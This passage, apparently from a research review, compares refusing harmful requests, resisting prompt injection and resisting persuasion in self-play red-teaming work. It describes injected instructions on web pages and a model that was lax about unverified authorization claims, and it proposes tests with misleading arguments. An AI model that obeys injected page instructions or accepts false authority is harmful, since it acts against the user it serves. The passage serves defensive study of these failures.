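A defender in these experiments has to decide whether to help, while a receiver in a persuasion experiment has to decide what is true. The tasks overlap when a harmful request comes with a reason for granting it, because the defender then has to notice that the reason is false or would not justify the request even if true. But a defender can often refuse based on the request itself, without judging the reason.

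Ignoring injected instructions depends even less on judging arguments. If a web page contains instructions to do something the user did not ask for, the model should ignore them, however good the reasons given, because the page has no authority over it. A model can therefore resist many prompt injections by following a rule about who may give it instructions. A similar rule against accepting arguments from users would make it reject every correction. The model still has to use the facts on the page, and a misleading argument there could give it a false belief without including any instructions.

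Earlier results suggest that resistance in one setting does not guarantee resistance in another. Tan and colleagues' balanced training worked far better on safety questions than on academic ones. Claude Mythos 5.1 resisted prompt injection well but was less careful than Opus 5 about unverified claims of authorization.

The tests of Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and Safety Self-Play cover harmful requests, harmless requests and general ability, but not whether a defender keeps a correct answer when someone argues against it. The closest test is TruthfulQA, which asks multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, but nobody argues for the wrong answers. Qwen2.5-14B scored 51.8% on it before self-play and 52.4% after. Researchers could test the models from these experiments, including the attacker-only models that Liu and colleagues never tested as defenders, with both misleading and sound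 arguments before and after training.
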